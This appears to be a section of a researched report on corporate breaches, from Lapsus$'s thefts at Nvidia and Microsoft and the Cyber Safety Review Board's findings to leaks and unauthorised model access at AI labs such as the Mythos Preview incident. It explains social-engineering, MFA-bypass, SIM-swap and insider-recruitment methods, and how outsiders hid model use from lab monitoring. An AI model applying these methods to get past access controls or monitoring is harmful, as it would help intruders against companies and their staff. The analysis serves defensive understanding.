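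Early reports were often wrong about the group. Several described it as South American, probably because many of its first victims were in Latin America and some of its advertisements were in Portuguese. The security firm Flashpoint thought the people behind it were likely experienced. On 24 March, news came that British police had arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in an investigation into a hacking group. Robert Silvers, who chaired a US government review of the attacks, later called Lapsus$ "loosely organized" and said some of its members were teenagers, according to CPO Magazine's *CSRB Exposes Lapsus$ Hacker Group’s Cyber Extortion Activities*.

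Some of the people around the group continued hacking. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traced one participant in the group's private chats to Thalha Jubair, a Londoner. In June 2026 Jubair pleaded guilty to conspiring to attack Transport for London's computer systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) attributes that attack to a later group, Scattered Spider.

### Nvidia: what the company confirmed

The break-in at Nvidia happened on 23 February 2022. At first, the company said little more than that it was investigating. On 1 March, after Lapsus$ had begun publishing files, Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee login credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information". In the same statement, reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia said it had no evidence of ransomware on its systems and expected no disruption to its business.

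"Some" could mean anything from one folder to most of the company's designs. CyberScoop also asked about a Telegraph report that the incident had partly shut down Nvidia's operations for two days, but the spokesperson did not answer. Strangers were already downloading the files by then, and Nvidia confirmed about as little of the theft as it could.

Lapsus$ claimed to have far more, over a terabyte of data that included schematics, drivers (the programs that let a computer use a graphics card) and firmware (the software built into the card itself). ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* reported that the group also threatened to release everything it had on Nvidia's most recent and future flagship cards. If the claims were true, Lapsus$ had designs for unreleased Nvidia products.

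The leaked files prove that the group got into Nvidia's systems, but not that it took a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* put the amount leaked by early March at 20 gigabytes, about 2% of the claim. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate how much they have yet to release. Nvidia could have corrected the figure, but its statement gave no volume. The terabyte figure is best treated as the thieves' claim, although many accounts of the case now state it as fact.

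The stolen logins are better documented, because outsiders could examine them. *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, reports over 70,000 employee email addresses with password hashes. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often recover a weak password from it by trying many guesses. According to the entry, hackers cracked many of these hashes and passed them around.

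Nvidia had only about 20,000 employees at the time. Digital Trends repeated a suggestion that the list included former staff, or people with several accounts. Either would make the leak less serious than one affecting 70,000 current employees, provided Nvidia had closed the old accounts properly. At Rockstar, a former employee's login still worked once the intruders were inside.

Nvidia did not explain in its statement how the attackers got in. The best evidence comes from the 2023 trial, where the jury saw Telegram chats in which the gang told a hired accomplice to call Nvidia's staff help desk and pretend to be an employee in order to get login details. Western Balkans University's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD after the hacking he did* reposts a court report that describes these chats. The report doesn't say that the call worked, but prosecutors probably wouldn't have dwelt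 on it if it hadn't.

### Mining limits and a demand for open source

Lapsus$ told Nvidia to issue an update removing Lite Hash Rate, a feature that made some Nvidia graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. Forkast explains that Nvidia had added the feature in 2021 to deter miners, who had been buying up cards that gamers wanted. The group then also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source "from now on and forever", meaning that anyone could read, change and share the code.

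Nvidia would have had to publish some of its secrets to stop the group from publishing others, and it could not have checked whether the group had deleted anything.

Lapsus$ presented all this as a service to gamers and miners. That was probably at least partly for show, since TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reported that the group also claimed to be selling a way around the mining limit, and the court report says it demanded a ransom.

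The group also claimed that Nvidia had retaliated by attacking its computer with ransomware. Nvidia's denial didn't address this, since it concerned ransomware on Nvidia's own systems. Nvidia may have remotely locked or erased a machine it didn't recognise, which the owner might well have taken for an attack, but this is only a guess. At other companies, Lapsus$ registered its own computers with the victim's network, and companies can often lock or erase registered devices remotely.

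### The expired certificates

The most concrete harm from the Nvidia leak came from two code-signing certificates, which a company uses to digitally sign its programs. Windows uses the signature to check that a program comes from that company and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that older hardware would keep working. Within days of the leak, security researchers found malicious programs that carried Nvidia's signature, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. The security company Sophos later described a malicious driver, one version of which was signed with a leaked Nvidia certificate. Drivers run with deep access to the computer, and Sophos considers it much harder to get a malicious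 driver past the signature check than to write one.

Researchers had the signed files, so the evidence of this harm doesn't depend on the thieves' claims. The harm also fell largely on people who had no connection with Nvidia. Nvidia could truthfully say that it expected no disruption to its own business, but that didn't account for the people whose computers were now easier to attack.

### Microsoft: one account, 250 projects

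On Sunday 20 March 2022, Lapsus$ posted a screenshot that appeared to show the inside of Microsoft's system for storing source code. The next day it published a 9-gigabyte download. TechRadar reported that the download held code from more than 250 projects, and that the group claimed it included 90% of the code for the search engine Bing and 45% of the code for Bing Maps and for Cortana, a voice assistant. Other reports, such as Techzine's *Microsoft confirms hack by Lapsus$*, gave a total of 37 gigabytes. The two figures may well describe the same files before and after unpacking.

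Microsoft responded on the Tuesday, in one paragraph near the end of a long report on Lapsus$, which it called DEV-0537. Microsoft (2022) wrote that the intruders had compromised a single account with "limited access", and that no customer code or data was involved. IT World Canada pointed out that Lapsus$ had never claimed to have customer code. Microsoft noted the group's claim to have taken source code but did not quite confirm it. When a reporter asked about this directly, the company said it had "nothing further to share", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft confirms breach, attributes attack to Lapsus$*.

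"Limited access" and the figure of 250 projects could both be accurate, though they are hard to reconcile. In an earlier post, Microsoft (2020) described an "inner source" approach, in which it makes source code widely viewable within the company, as open-source projects do in public. An ordinary account could therefore read a lot of code without being able to change any of it. Microsoft may have meant that the access was limited in what the account could do, although most readers would assume that the account couldn't see much.

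Microsoft said its team was already investigating the compromised account when Lapsus$ announced the break-in, and that the announcement led it to step in while the group was still at work. A member of Lapsus$ admitted on Telegram that the download had been cut off. This story is probably true, since the two sides agree and neither gains much from it. It makes the group look foolish, and Microsoft has to concede that the group's boasting sped up its response.

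Microsoft's account is only partly reassuring, because the group still took gigabytes of code even though the company had some warning before the group announced the intrusion. Outsiders can't tell how much longer a quieter thief would have had. Microsoft benefited from the group's wish for an audience, as Rockstar did when Kurtaj messaged everyone at the company.

Microsoft was also writing within days of the break-in, and said it was still investigating the group's latest attacks. Such early statements can be incomplete. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different group, Midnight Blizzard, had got into a small percentage of its corporate email accounts. In March it added that the intruders were using what they had found in those emails to try to break in elsewhere, and had reached source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group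 accessed source code and internal systems* (2024). The January statement wasn't necessarily dishonest, but anyone who relied on it alone would have badly underestimated the intrusion.

### How the group got its logins

The rest of Microsoft's report is more informative than the paragraph about Microsoft itself. The company had watched the group attack many organisations, including some of its customers, and could describe those attacks more freely than the one on itself. The report also recommends several security products that Microsoft sells, which is a reason for some caution about its advice but hardly a reason to doubt its list of the group's methods. The group's own advertisements and chats support much of that list.

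Microsoft lists four ways Lapsus$ obtained logins. One was Redline, malicious software that collects the passwords and session tokens saved on an infected computer. Another was buying passwords and tokens from other thieves on criminal forums, so an employee's original mistake could have happened weeks earlier and had nothing to do with Lapsus$.

A 2021 theft from the game publisher Electronic Arts shows how little effort such a theft could take. The hackers told the news site Motherboard that they had bought a token for the company's Slack, used it to pose as an employee, and persuaded someone in IT support to let them into the internal network. They then demanded money for not publishing 780 gigabytes of source code. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracked Lapsus$, told KrebsOnSecurity that at least one of its members had taken part. Her evidence was a Telegram account number that linked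 the group's apparent leader to the name used by whoever first announced the theft.

The third method was to pay insiders. Lapsus$ advertised for recruits who worked at phone companies, large software and gaming companies, call centres, or any of their suppliers. A willing employee would hand over a password and approve the MFA prompt, or install a program that let the group control a work computer. One of its core members had offered workers at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week. Microsoft says it found cases where recruited insiders let the group in, but it doesn't say how many there were or what the group paid them.

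Finally, the group searched public code repositories, where programmers share their work, for passwords and keys left there by accident. It did not have to deceive or pay anyone to get them.

Many of the victims used MFA, so a password was often not enough. The group could get around MFA with a stolen session token. Otherwise it might send repeated prompts to an employee's phone, sometimes late at night, until the person approved one. It also took over phone numbers by bribing or tricking phone company staff, so that it would receive codes sent by text message. And it had a native English speaker call help desks with prepared answers to questions such as a mother's maiden name.

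KrebsOnSecurity (2022) found from the group's private chats, which leaked later, that Lapsus$ had no trouble getting into employee accounts by purchase, theft or persuasion. The harder step seems to have been enrolling one of its own phones or computers, which it usually did by deceiving someone on the staff. Prosecutors in the Rockstar case used the word "enrollment" about the iPhone, and the chats make it more likely that the prosecutors meant the same trick.

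Once inside, the group looked for accounts with more access. It searched Slack, Teams, internal documents and code for passwords that employees had written down or shared, and it exploited known flaws in internal servers that the company hadn't updated. In some cases it deleted systems after copying what it wanted, then joined the conference calls where staff were discussing how to respond, because nobody checked who was on the line.

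Microsoft never said which of these methods had worked against it, only that the tactics in its own case "reflect" those in the report.

### Does source code need to be secret?

Microsoft also wrote that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure", and that "viewing source code does not lead to elevation of risk". It had taken the same position more than a year earlier, in December 2020, when it disclosed that the hackers behind the SolarWinds attacks, a Russian state-sponsored group, had looked at some of its source code. It explained then that its security planning assumes attackers already know the code.

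The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Well-designed software can stay secure even when attackers have read its source code, and the code of much widely used software is public. A company whose product is safe only while its code is secret is already at risk, because thousands of its own staff can read the code and some of them will leave.

But the claim only holds if the code contains no secrets, such as passwords and keys. Microsoft (2021) made this fairly clear when it finished investigating the SolarWinds intrusion. The hackers' search terms suggested that they were looking for secrets. Microsoft forbids its programmers to put these in code and runs automatic checks for them. It searched the affected repositories again, including old versions, and found no live credentials.

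Microsoft doesn't mention a similar check in its paragraph on Lapsus$. An analyst at the security firm Digital Shadows said the leaked files reportedly included private keys and certificates, according to Duo's *Microsoft Confirms Hack by Lapsus$ Group*. These may have been test keys or long out of date, but criminals used Nvidia's certificates even though those had expired.

The scale was also different. The SolarWinds hackers mostly viewed a few files at a time and never reached all the code for a single product. If Lapsus$ was telling the truth about Bing, a group with teenage members took a much larger share of one product's code than a state intelligence operation had.

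Microsoft's claim also covers only security. A competitor might learn something from the code that ranks Bing's search results even if that code contained no passwords or flaws, though it is hard to say how much. People in the games industry doubted in 2003 that stolen code was worth much to a rival, and there is no public sign that anyone used the Lapsus$ download to build a better search engine.

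Microsoft takes almost the opposite position on model weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models with dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. If Microsoft rates a model as high-risk, it encrypts the weights. For its most capable models, it also limits access to the weights to core research and to safety and security teams, with no "inner source" sharing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found a commitment to protect weights from theft in every AI developer's policy it studied.

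The two positions are consistent. Microsoft can plan for attackers who know how its software works because the software can still keep them out, but attackers who hold the weights already have what the security was meant to protect.

The framework sets a target that security for high-risk models should hold against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Lapsus$ was a cybercrime group that recruited insiders, so it is a fair example of what these measures have to stop. Limiting who can reach the weights would have made many of the logins it bought useless for stealing them. It would do less against a bribed member of the research team, who has legitimate access and can approve the login prompt.

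## What reviews of many intrusions found

Microsoft's 2022 report on Lapsus$ described attacks that Microsoft itself had observed. In August 2023 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published a broader study, *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups*. It is the best source on whether the break-ins at Nvidia, Microsoft and Rockstar were unusual, and it also covers organisations that kept the intruders out.

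### Who the board heard from

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to study serious cyber incidents and recommend changes. Its members came from government and industry, and included its chair, Robert Silvers, a senior official at the department; its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google; and Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency. Joyce (2023) wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* that the hackers had broken into some of the world's best-defended companies with "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques".

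The board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, security firms and police, and read about 130 public sources. It approached victims that had already disclosed an attack. It could not compel anyone to answer its questions, and some organisations known to have been attacked declined to take part. Its leaders urged Congress to give it a limited power to demand evidence.

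Many of the review's footnotes identify the source only as "Cybersecurity Company", so readers can't tell how many firms supplied the information. Because other footnotes cite Microsoft's 2022 report and KrebsOnSecurity, the review is partly repeating those two sources where it agrees with them.

The review is less reliable on individual thefts, because its lists mix press reports, hackers' claims and statements from victims. According to one entry, the Rockstar hacker published source code for two flagship games, but the footnote cites his own forum post, so how much code he released is still unclear. Another entry lists about 150 gigabytes of data released from Nvidia, which is much more than had appeared by early March 2022 but far less than the terabyte Lapsus$ claimed.

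The board also studied several related groups, because members moved between them and investigators often couldn't tell which group was behind an attack. Its findings therefore apply to a type of attacker more than to one group.

### Codes by text message

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that common kinds of MFA are not good enough against these attackers. It was most critical of codes sent by text message or phone call, which Lapsus$ had intercepted by taking over phone numbers.

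When a customer loses a phone, the phone company has to move their number to a new SIM card. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets someone else's number moved to their own card. They may trick or bribe staff, or take over an employee's account and make the change themselves in the company's system. They can then have a website text them a login code or a link to reset the password.

The board heard of shop staff who made such swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. An attacker could also pay someone else to arrange a swap. KrebsOnSecurity reports that, according to prosecutors, Thalha Jubair helped run a Telegram channel whose members sold SIM swaps as a service.

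Lapsus$ also tried to get into the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. This suggests that phone companies could have protected their other customers better.

### Prompts and help desks

A login prompt in a phone app doesn't depend on the SIM card, but the user still has to judge whether the login is genuine. The groups wore people down with repeated prompts, and sometimes they messaged employees while posing as the help desk and asked them to approve a prompt.

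Some companies switched to number matching, where the user must type a number shown on the login screen. An employee woken by an unexpected prompt has no number to type. But an attacker on the phone with the employee can read the number out, because the login screen is on the attacker's computer.

The board called number matching an improvement for some organisations, and found that hardware keys built on a standard called FIDO2 withstood attacks best. Such a key only works with the website it was registered for, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful from it. The employee also has no code to read out.

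Even a hardware key gives little protection if the help desk will replace it for any caller who tells a convincing story. Support staff get many genuine calls about lost phones, and their job is to get people working again. One victim of these attacks began checking employees' identities by video before resetting their MFA.

Besides deceiving employees, the intruders took advantage of poor security inside the companies. Once inside, they found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud keys in Slack. One security company estimated that 40–60% of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The flaws were well known, and researchers saw no use of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. A company with a perfectly trained help desk could therefore still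 have been compromised if it neglected its updates and one employee made a mistake.

### Outsourced work

The board found that the groups often targeted companies that do outsourced work such as customer support or data entry. These suppliers need access to their clients' systems and sometimes have weaker defences than their clients. An attacker who gets into one supplier may be able to reach several clients.

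The board's example is the January 2022 break-in at Okta, which began on a contractor's computer. The intruders' real targets were Okta's customers, whom they tried to reach through the contractor and then Okta.

Some clients had never included these suppliers in their own security planning, and most contracts didn't clearly set out who was responsible for what in an attack. Afterwards, some clients brought the work back in-house. Those that kept their suppliers found it hard to check whether security had improved. The review cites a survey in which only 34% of respondents believed a supplier would tell them about a breach.

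### The organisations that held out

The board also heard about organisations that repelled these groups or recovered quickly. They tended to have several layers of defence, including strong MFA and monitoring that detected unusual account activity early. Some had set up a separate channel for emergencies, so intruders in the company's chat could not follow the response. Expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect accounts against social engineering.

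This comparison is useful, but the review doesn't report how many organisations resisted the attacks, how many of those used hardware keys, or how many used the keys and still lost data. Companies with hardware keys may also have had larger security teams, which could explain some of the protection attributed to the keys. It is also easy to call a company's defences "mature" after they have stopped an attack, so the label may partly reflect the outcome.

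The review isn't entirely consistent about MFA either. Its summary lists app-based methods among those that made organisations especially resilient, although attackers repeatedly got past simple prompts. The evidence for hardware keys is more convincing, because it is clear why a fake login page can't defeat them.

The closest thing to a success rate comes from a campaign of fake text messages in the summer of 2022. According to KrebsOnSecurity, hackers stole single sign-on logins from employees at hundreds of companies, which led to intrusions and data thefts at more than 130 organisations. If both figures are roughly right, a stolen login often didn't lead to a known break-in. But there is no count of the employees who ignored the messages, and some companies may never have noticed an intruder.

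### Ten recommendations

The board made ten recommendations, two of which were about logins. It wanted the technology industry to start moving away from text-message codes immediately, and eventually from passwords too. It also wanted organisations to require a fresh check with a hardware key or similar device before each sensitive action, such as gaining administrator rights, which would limit what a thief could do with a stolen session token. Each organisation would decide which actions were sensitive, and a game studio might well include downloading its source code.

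Two more recommendations were about SIM swaps. Phone companies should tightly control who can make them, and might delay a swap by up to 24 hours if a customer can't prove their identity. Regulators should collect figures on fraudulent swaps and penalise lax companies. The other six recommendations covered preparation for attacks, suppliers and law enforcement, including programmes to steer teenagers away from hacking.

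The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* notes that US regulators adopted rules against SIM swaps in November 2023. Hackers had already used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM, a month after the board published its earlier review of intrusions.

### Electronic Arts and Uber

Two other well-documented break-ins followed much the same course. One was the 2021 theft of source code from Electronic Arts (EA), including the code for the football game FIFA 21 and for Frostbite, the engine behind several of EA's other games. The hackers told Motherboard that they got into Slack with a token they had bought for $10. They then told IT support that they had lost their phone at a party the night before and needed a multi-factor authentication token for the corporate network. This worked twice. On the network they found a service that developers used to compile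 games, and from there they reached the source code.

This account is better supported than most, because the hackers provided screenshots, including the Slack chats, and EA confirmed the outline. *EA just suffered a major hack* (Vanian, 2021) quotes the company's more guarded public statement that the thieves took a "limited amount of game source code and related tools", while the hackers claimed 780 gigabytes. The hackers took secret code, but FIFA 21 was already on sale, and EA has not confirmed that they took any unreleased game.

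According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker who breached the company in September 2022 probably bought a contractor's password after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. MFA prompts kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts, and through them into Slack and other tools.

Uber doesn't explain how the attacker got from one contractor's account to the others, but the board's review may. It cites an analysis of the Uber breach for one of its examples of a badly stored password, a powerful login written into a script in a shared network folder. Uber also credits its monitoring with identifying the problem quickly, but doesn't say whether that happened before or after the attacker posted a message to the whole company on Slack.

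A 2023 theft from Insomniac Games, a Sony-owned studio, exposed material from an unreleased Wolverine game. It is hard to compare with the others because no public account explains in similar detail how the thieves got in.

All these companies are famous, so they are a poor sample of companies in general. A broader study by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by the Cyber Safety Review Board, found that 73% of data breaches involved a human element, such as social engineering. Attackers therefore deceive staff at less famous companies too, though more than a quarter of the breaches had no human element.

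### The same trick in 2026

On 16 July 2026 a judge in London sentenced Jubair and another young man, Owen Flowers, to five and a half years each for breaking into the computer systems of Transport for London. According to a senior police officer cited in Poireault (2026), *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*, they got partial login details from criminal marketplaces, then used social engineering to have an employee's second login factor reset. It took them several attempts.

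Such persistence makes a fairly careful help desk much less safe. If staff turned away nine out of ten false callers and each attempt had the same chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about two times in three.

The National Crime Agency puts the losses and recovery costs at £29 million. All 28,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords, which was slow but prevented an intruder from getting a new password by phone. The attack was in August and September 2024, so the convictions are weak evidence on whether companies have improved since then.

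In May 2026, Microsoft described an attack on one organisation by hackers it calls Storm-2949. Microsoft believes the hackers started password resets in employees' names and persuaded the employees to approve the MFA prompts, probably by posing as IT support. They could then set a new password, remove the employee's phone from the account and register their own. They did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers.

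Limits on what each account could do slowed the hackers down. They tried to secure lasting access, but the account they were using lacked the necessary permissions, and network restrictions probably kept them out of the main application they wanted. But one employee had owner rights over a store of passwords and keys. Within four minutes the hackers had changed the store's settings and opened dozens of secrets, which Microsoft believes included the login for that application.

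In September 2026 Microsoft reported another series of intrusions, which it had been seeing since May. The attackers call employees on their personal phones, claim to be from the IT help desk, and often say that a passkey urgently needs updating. A passkey is a login key stored on a phone or computer. It resists fake websites in the same way as a hardware key, and is the sort of protection the board had recommended.

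The callers often use the passkey only as an excuse to send the employee to a copy of the company's login page, which captures the password and session token. Or they get the employee to enter a code on Microsoft's real login page, which gives the caller access. In one case the intruder got past MFA a minute after first trying to sign in, and was requesting access to the company's document sites ten minutes later.

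That victim was using a weaker form of MFA, so the case isn't evidence that passkeys fail. Employees are probably easier to trick while a company is switching to passkeys, because they expect setup messages and a call from IT sounds plausible.

Microsoft runs login systems for many organisations and can see things others can't, so its reports are good evidence that the trick still works, though they don't show how often it fails.

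### Thieves who keep quiet

Many of these cases are well known because the intruders, like Lapsus$, wanted attention. Jubair and Flowers streamed some of their attack to a live audience, and investigators found videos of it on Flowers's laptop. Someone stealing code for a rival company or a government would have no reason to seek attention.

Storm-2949 was more discreet, deleting the firewall rules it had changed and trying to clear the logs on several machines. Microsoft found it anyway, but a group that hid its activity better might not appear in any review.

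The record may also be misleading about methods. A thief who doesn't mind being discovered can ring the help desk repeatedly or send login prompts all night, but one who wants to stay for years might prefer to recruit an insider or use a flaw that nobody else knows about. The board's review found no use of zero-days by these particular groups, and it would be risky to assume the same of a foreign intelligence service.

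The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the board that companies sometimes hire private investigators and never report the attack to either agency. Other victims keep quiet because they worry about lawsuits, regulators or their reputation.

A company may not even know what there is to report. In the passkey cases, Microsoft found that an employee's memory of a call or text message was sometimes the only evidence of how the break-in had started. If the employee is too embarrassed to mention it, the company could have no explanation.

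## Leaks and unauthorised access at AI labs

Leaks at AI labs are more direct evidence about unreleased models than leaks at game studios, but they are less well documented. A jury heard how Kurtaj got into Rockstar, whereas most public information about the AI lab leaks comes from journalists and the labs' own statements, often within days of the event. The most relevant case is from April 2026, when outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while it was open only to chosen partners.

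### A model for about fifty organisations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, and had written working exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws). According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic limited access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. The scheme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and about 40 other organisations also got access.

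David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, called the leak "bound to happen" in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He thought that thousands of employees across the fifty partner organisations probably had access. His reasoning is sensible, but the number is a guess, and the known route in was through a contractor who worked on evaluating Anthropic's models, not through one of the launch partners.

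### The Discord group

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documentation and on one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

The forum was a private Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They used bots to search GitHub, where programmers share code, and other unsecured websites for details that Anthropic and other labs had left there, according to Slashdot's post of the same title, which quotes Bloomberg at length.

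One member's job gave them an advantage over the others. An Anthropic contractor had hired them to evaluate Anthropic models and had given them permission to use the models and the evaluation software. Bloomberg did not name the contractor, for security reasons.

The group still had to find Mythos. Labs' endpoint addresses tend to follow a pattern, so the group made an educated guess at the address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said that a recent breach at Mercor, a company that provides training data to AI labs, had revealed details of the format.

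Mercor had confirmed that breach only days earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers had first tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use in their AI software, which gave them a way into Mercor and other companies that had installed it. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer attacks, noted that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code.

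Lapsus$ is the name of the group that stole from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022, but it isn't clear whether any of the same people were involved in the Mercor breach. The security news site teiss reported that Mercor had not confirmed a connection with Lapsus$, and that no one had independently verified how much data the group had. A machine-written news summary from the OECD, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach.

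The group apparently combined a login from one supplier with a naming pattern from another. Neither should have been enough by itself, because a stranger who knew the address would have had no permission to use the model, and the contractor might not have known where to find it.

The address and the contractor's account together should not have been enough to gain access. A secret address is poor protection, and a well-designed endpoint also checks whether the account may use the requested model. That check may have been missing, or it may have let in anyone with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The contractor's account may also have had more rights than the work needed. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor, which fits all three explanations.

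### Two weeks of building websites

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model at that time. Its activity on other days is harder to establish. According to Bloomberg's source, the members wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. They gave Mythos tasks such as building simple websites, and avoided anything to do with hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

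The source had an obvious reason to describe the group as harmless, and that claim could be checked only against Anthropic's logs. But the precaution makes sense, because a lab whose monitoring mainly looks for dangerous requests could easily miss an unauthorised user who asks for a web page.

The unauthorised users had query access, which Anthropic could end by closing an account or cancelling a key. If they had intended harm, ending their access would not have undone all the damage, because two weeks is long enough to ask for many exploits.

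Lindner went much further, telling Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" had got in, then China had already breached the model. He offered no evidence of this, though it is a reasonable warning about what a capable intelligence service could do.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

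Anthropic's statement is narrower than it sounds. The group was getting answers from Mythos, so it was using some of the computers that served the model to Anthropic's partners without permission. Anthropic probably meant that nobody had moved from the vendor's environment into the rest of its network. The statement was also early, since *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported on 22 April that the investigation was still going on and the full extent of the access was unclear.

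The investigation may have led to the data-labelling contractors who, according to a later article in The Next Web, got an API key through a security hole. The month and the model match, and the outside tip that led Anthropic to the contractors could have been a call from a Bloomberg reporter.

The two versions differ. Bloomberg described a group of hobbyists that included one contractor, and did not mention a stolen key. If both are accurate, they could well describe one incident, in which the group used the key to send requests and guessed the address to send them to. But they could also describe two separate incidents in the same month, which would be worse for Anthropic.

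Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". This claim has less support, because the screenshots and demonstration were reportedly of Mythos. The contractors in The Next Web's article did use several models outside their assigned work, which makes the claim a little more believable, but some or all of the others may have been models that anyone could buy.

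### The draft blog post

The public had learned about Mythos twelve days before the announcement, through an unrelated mistake. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a data store that anyone could search. Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog.

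The software Anthropic used to publish its blog made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Evidently somebody hadn't, so anyone could read the files without breaking in. Anthropic called this "human error" and removed public access to the files after Fortune told the company about the problem.

Most of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos. A few were more private, including one whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and one about a retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house. The draft post revealed that Anthropic had finished training Mythos, that the model was expensive to run, and that it belonged to a new tier, called Capybara, above the company's Opus models.

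The leak exposed product information that would be quite valuable to a competitor wondering how far ahead Anthropic was. The reports mention no weights, keys or logins among the files.

The Discord group got in on 7 April, when Anthropic was making the model's name public anyway, which makes it less likely that the March leak led to the access. The group collected this kind of material, and the leak had revealed the name, but at most that gave people like them twelve days' notice of what to look for.

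In another accident at around the same time, Anthropic exposed some of its source code. The OECD's summary treats this as a leak, not a hack. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), an article on a site for investors, reports that Anthropic source files were exposed for about three hours, possibly in the same incident. Three hours is long enough to download some code, and anyone who saved the files has a permanent copy, just as if they had stolen them.

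Miller also reports that in April some unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared as options in Codex, the company's coding tool. If users could run them, OpenAI had given out query access by mistake, and using it would have taken even less effort than the Discord group's guess. An investors' site is weak evidence for either story.

### OpenAI's forum and Anthropic's Slack

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of its technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, and Woollacott covered it in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. According to the Times, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual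 and had taken no customer data.

That incident exposed knowledge whose value is nearly impossible to judge from outside, because a forum thread might contain a trivial complaint or an idea that saves a rival six months of work.

Anthropic had a similar loss in October 2026, though the people responsible reported it to the company. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools and took part in a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents used flaws in business software made by other companies.

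Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software, so the 12-hour figure may cover only the time after they turned to outside products. Either way, the episode suggests that Anthropic's own software was harder to attack than the products it had connected to its systems.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, adds that the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

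Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's invitation. He thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but he called the underlying problem common.

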